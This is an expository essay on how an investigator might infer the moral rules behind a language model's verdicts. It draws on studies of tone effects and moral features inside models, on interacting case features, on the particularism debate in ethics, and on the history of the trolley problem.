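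Some of these answers may not be moral verdicts. The prompt described something that had happened to "you" and asked "which of the following would you do?", and Qwen's written reasoning included predictions about what a person in a bad mood would do. But the models also judged other people more harshly. Across 500 everyday actions, unpleasant text raised Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%, while neutral text raised it to 17%. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 29% to 33% with unpleasant text and to 35% with neutral text, so again the mood was not the cause. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but did not remove it.

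Tone may correlate with a real feature and mislead someone inducing a rule. If the lies that benefit the speaker's side tend to involve mobs and threats, the effect of an unpleasant story could be mistaken for the effect of B. The investigator can check by putting the same unpleasant passage before two cases that differ only in B. If the verdicts still differ, tone doesn't explain the difference.

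Looking inside the model can mislead in a similar way. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to see whether the internal components that seem responsible for moral verdicts respond to moral content, to any judgment based on a norm, or just to the word "morally". It used 227 pairs of short phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, some in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, and some only in how good a thing was. Each phrase appeared with and without "morally" after it.

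One kind of component did respond to the word "morally": features that the researchers extracted from the models' internal activity with sparse autoencoders and selected because they separated moral prompts from neutral ones. In one test on a small Llama model, these features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts, which fell to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally". On neutral prompts, activation rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was the last word. In all 14 sets of features, a phrase about something like a good harvest, followed by "is morally", produced at least 70% of the response that a moral phrase did. An investigator who took such a feature for the model's moral consideration would be mistaken, because the feature detects a word in the question. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed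 features that respond to content.

The attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, behaved differently. For each model, Liga and colleagues found the ten heads with the clearest effect on moral answers by copying a head's output from one phrase of a pair to the other and measuring the change. Those heads did not depend on the word "morally", and they contributed as much to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral ones. On 400 ordinary scenarios from another dataset, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

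If a model uses the same process to judge a theft and a rude remark, the candidate rules may be missing a consideration that no moral theory lists, such as whether a lie was tactless or careless. It would be sensible for the investigator to vary such details too.

### Pairs of features and changes of context

Changing one detail at a time can fail even when the right detail is among those changed. If the investigator starts from a lie that prevents no harm, the model rejects it with or without B, so B seems not to matter. Fidelity can be just as misleading. If all eight types are equally common, the best rule using only H and the best rule using only B each score 75%, the same as "never permitted", while a rule using both features can score 100%. A program that tests one feature at a time and keeps only those that raise fidelity would therefore keep neither.

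The remedy is to write all four versions of a story. With $v$ equal to 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "impermissible", and subscripts for the features present, the interaction between H and B is

$$(v_{HB}-v_H)-(v_B-v_0) = (0-1)-(0-0) = -1.$$

A nonzero value means that the effect of one feature depends on the other. A points system could still fit, since a linear score can express "permitted if H and not B". But a points system can't express a reversal, where B counts for a lie without C and against a lie with C. Testing every pair among ten features takes 56 versions of one story: the original, ten with one feature added and 45 with two. It is best to start from more than one story, since a third feature may hide an interaction, just as the absence of H hides the effect of B.

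A model may also follow one rule between friends and another in business. Suppose it permits lies between friends that prevent serious harm and forbids all others, including every lie in business. If half the cases come from each setting, and half the lies in each setting prevent serious harm, the best single candidate rule is right 75% of the time, while two separate rules are always right. But the single rule "permitted if it prevents serious harm, except in business" does equally well, so context is another missing feature. Separate rules are worth using only when so much changes with the context that a single rule would be longer than the separate ones combined. Splitting the cases by context never worsens the fit to old verdicts, so the investigator should compare the two approaches on new ones.

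Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, found what might be such a change of rule. They gave many models 640 dilemmas about which of two groups a self-driving car should save, and used a language model to sort the stated reasons into eight kinds that appeal to outcomes and eight that appeal to duties or fairness. Every model appealed more to duties when the groups were the same size and more to outcomes when they were not, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Yet a single rule of saving the greater number, and being fair when the numbers are equal, could produce both patterns. The stated reasons are also weak evidence of what produced the choice, because they leaned towards duties when models gave them before choosing and towards outcomes when models gave them afterwards.

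### Whether there is a rule to find

Some philosophers would expect the search to fail. McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that ethics is uncodifiable. However carefully someone writes down what virtue requires, he thought, applying the code mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. In his view, a good person knows what to do through a way of seeing situations trained by experience and upbringing, and no set of rules captures that ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that this doesn't settle the matter, because a fluent speaker can also "just see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may have rules.

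Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of particularism, the view that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. His argument, summarized in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, starts from the holism of reasons, the idea that a fact that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour if the point is to protest against a bad law.

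Holism also explains why testing a feature in isolation can mislead. Dancy compares such a test to judging a footballer's contribution by asking what would have happened with nobody else on the field. For example, B has no effect unless H is present, so testing B alone would show no effect.

But holism by itself allows for rules. The rule "permitted if exactly one of C and B is present" is short and exact, yet under it B counts for some lies and against others. Critics of particularism likewise reply that reasons may vary with context in a way that somebody could write down. To rule this out, a particularist has to claim that no finite formula states how reasons combine into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker objects that it is then hard to understand what "counts in favour" means.

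Dancy also argues against repairing principles with exceptions. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless the promised act is immoral", then "and unless someone forced you to promise", with no obvious place to stop. Even if the list ended, Dancy says, the promise and all its conditions together would not be a reason to keep it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise only allows the promise to count as a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. An investigator who wants to predict verdicts can ignore this distinction, because "Permitted if H and not B" gives the right verdicts whether the absence of B is a reason or only a condition under which H is one.

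In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Richard Holton takes a position between the two camps. He holds that some principle explains each moral truth, but that no finite set of principles explains them all. Each principle contains an unspoken "and that's it". For example, an act is wrong if it is a lie and no other principle overrides this one. On that view, an investigator could keep adding correct exceptions and never finish.

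Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They grant that moral judgments change as we learn more facts. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when we learn that it saved a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. But people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases in ways that others can understand and often predict. They argue that this would be a mystery if right actions had nothing in common that a person could describe without moral words. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

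Particularists can answer that the actions do have something in common, but that only someone who shares the moral outlook can see it. To someone with no idea of kindness, a list of kind acts might look random. Dancy instead draws an analogy with the word "and". Competent speakers use it in "two and two make four", in "John and Mary lifted the boulder" and in "And what do you think you are doing?", though no core meaning covers all three. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty may know a range of differences that cruelty can make, and extend that range to new cases without a formula.

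The disagreement is partly about how much counts as a pattern. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two actions can't differ morally unless they differ in some other respect. So a list of every possible situation, each with its verdict, would be true and have no exceptions. Both sides agree that such a list is not a principle, because it is endless and explains nothing.

### Forty years of revising one rule

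The debate about runaway trolleys is an example of careful people repeatedly repairing a rule. In 1967, Philippa Foot asked why a tram driver who must hit either five people or one may steer towards the one, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give organs to five patients. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch, and Frances Kamm and others later added many cases.

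| Proposed rule | What it explains | Case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| The duty not to harm outweighs the duty to help (Foot) | The driver must harm someone either way. The surgeon could just fail to help. | A bystander could do nothing and harm nobody, yet most people think the bystander may turn the trolley. |
| Never use a person as a means | The bystander doesn't need the one person to be there. The surgeon needs the visitor's organs. | The side track loops back, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one. Thomson thought a bit of extra track could make no moral difference. |
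| You may redirect a threat from five people to one if the way you do it doesn't itself violate an important right (Thomson) | Turning a switch violates no such right. Pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley does. | The five sit on a turntable. Turning it saves them but crushes a bystander. Nobody has redirected the threat, yet Kamm thinks this permissible. |

Kamm's own principle depends, roughly, on whether the harm results from the good outcome itself or only from a means to it. It is more complicated than Foot's, and other philosophers dispute it too. Even a fixed solution can be interpreted in different ways. For example, *Tooley and the Trolley* discusses a reading of Thomson on which all six people have an equal claim not to be run over, so the five people's claims together give a reason to turn the trolley.

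Each of the philosophers' counterexamples changed one detail of an earlier case, which is how to test for a missing consideration. In 2008, Thomson decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all, so she gave up the verdict instead of repairing the rule. Someone describing a model's verdicts can't do that, because they have to treat the verdicts as data, however mistaken they seem.

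The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* reports that particularists are impressed by the fact that brilliant people have searched for true moral principles for centuries and no principle has won wide agreement. That is some evidence that there are no true moral principles, but there are other explanations. Philosophers also disagree about the verdicts, and they want a principle that justifies its verdicts, which is much harder to find than one that predicts them.

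### No rule and no short rule

McDowell and Dancy were writing about what is actually right, so their arguments don't apply directly to a model's verdicts. A model might follow a crude rule even if ethics has no rules. With the randomness in its answers turned off, a model is a program that turns each text into a verdict. That program is in one sense a rule without exceptions, though it consists of billions of numbers. The serious possibility for an AI model is therefore that no rule is short enough to be useful.

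That is possible because there are far more patterns of verdicts than short sentences. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 types of case, and so $2^{1024}$ patterns of verdicts, but a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows only about $2^{199}$ strings of 20 words. Even if every string stated a different rule, and we accepted rules that were wrong on up to 10% of the types of case, the strings would cover fewer than one in $2^{340}$ of the patterns. But most of the patterns are as irregular as coin tosses, and the verdicts of a model that has learned from human writing are unlikely to be that irregular. So we can't tell from this count how likely it is that a short rule fits, only that it isn't guaranteed.

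An investigator can get some evidence of why no candidate fits by recording the best fidelity on new cases at each rule length. If fidelity reaches the noise ceiling, the investigator can stop searching. If it levels off below the ceiling, as it does at 75% with only H and C, the problem is probably the vocabulary or the form of the rules. If it keeps rising by a point or so with each added condition, the model may be following a long rule, or a short one in terms that the vocabulary can only approximate.

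A second clue is how well a flexible predictor that reads the full text of each case predicts new verdicts. If it predicts them well, the verdicts follow a pattern that can be learned from examples, even if nobody can state it briefly. Jackson, Pettit and Smith made a similar argument about people. If the predictor does badly, it may just need more cases.

None of this can prove that no short rule exists, because a search covers only rules built from a given vocabulary, and that vocabulary may lack a needed word that nobody has thought of. Within a fixed vocabulary, proof is sometimes possible. For example, the 75% limit holds for every rule built from H and C, but with B added, a six-word rule is right every time.
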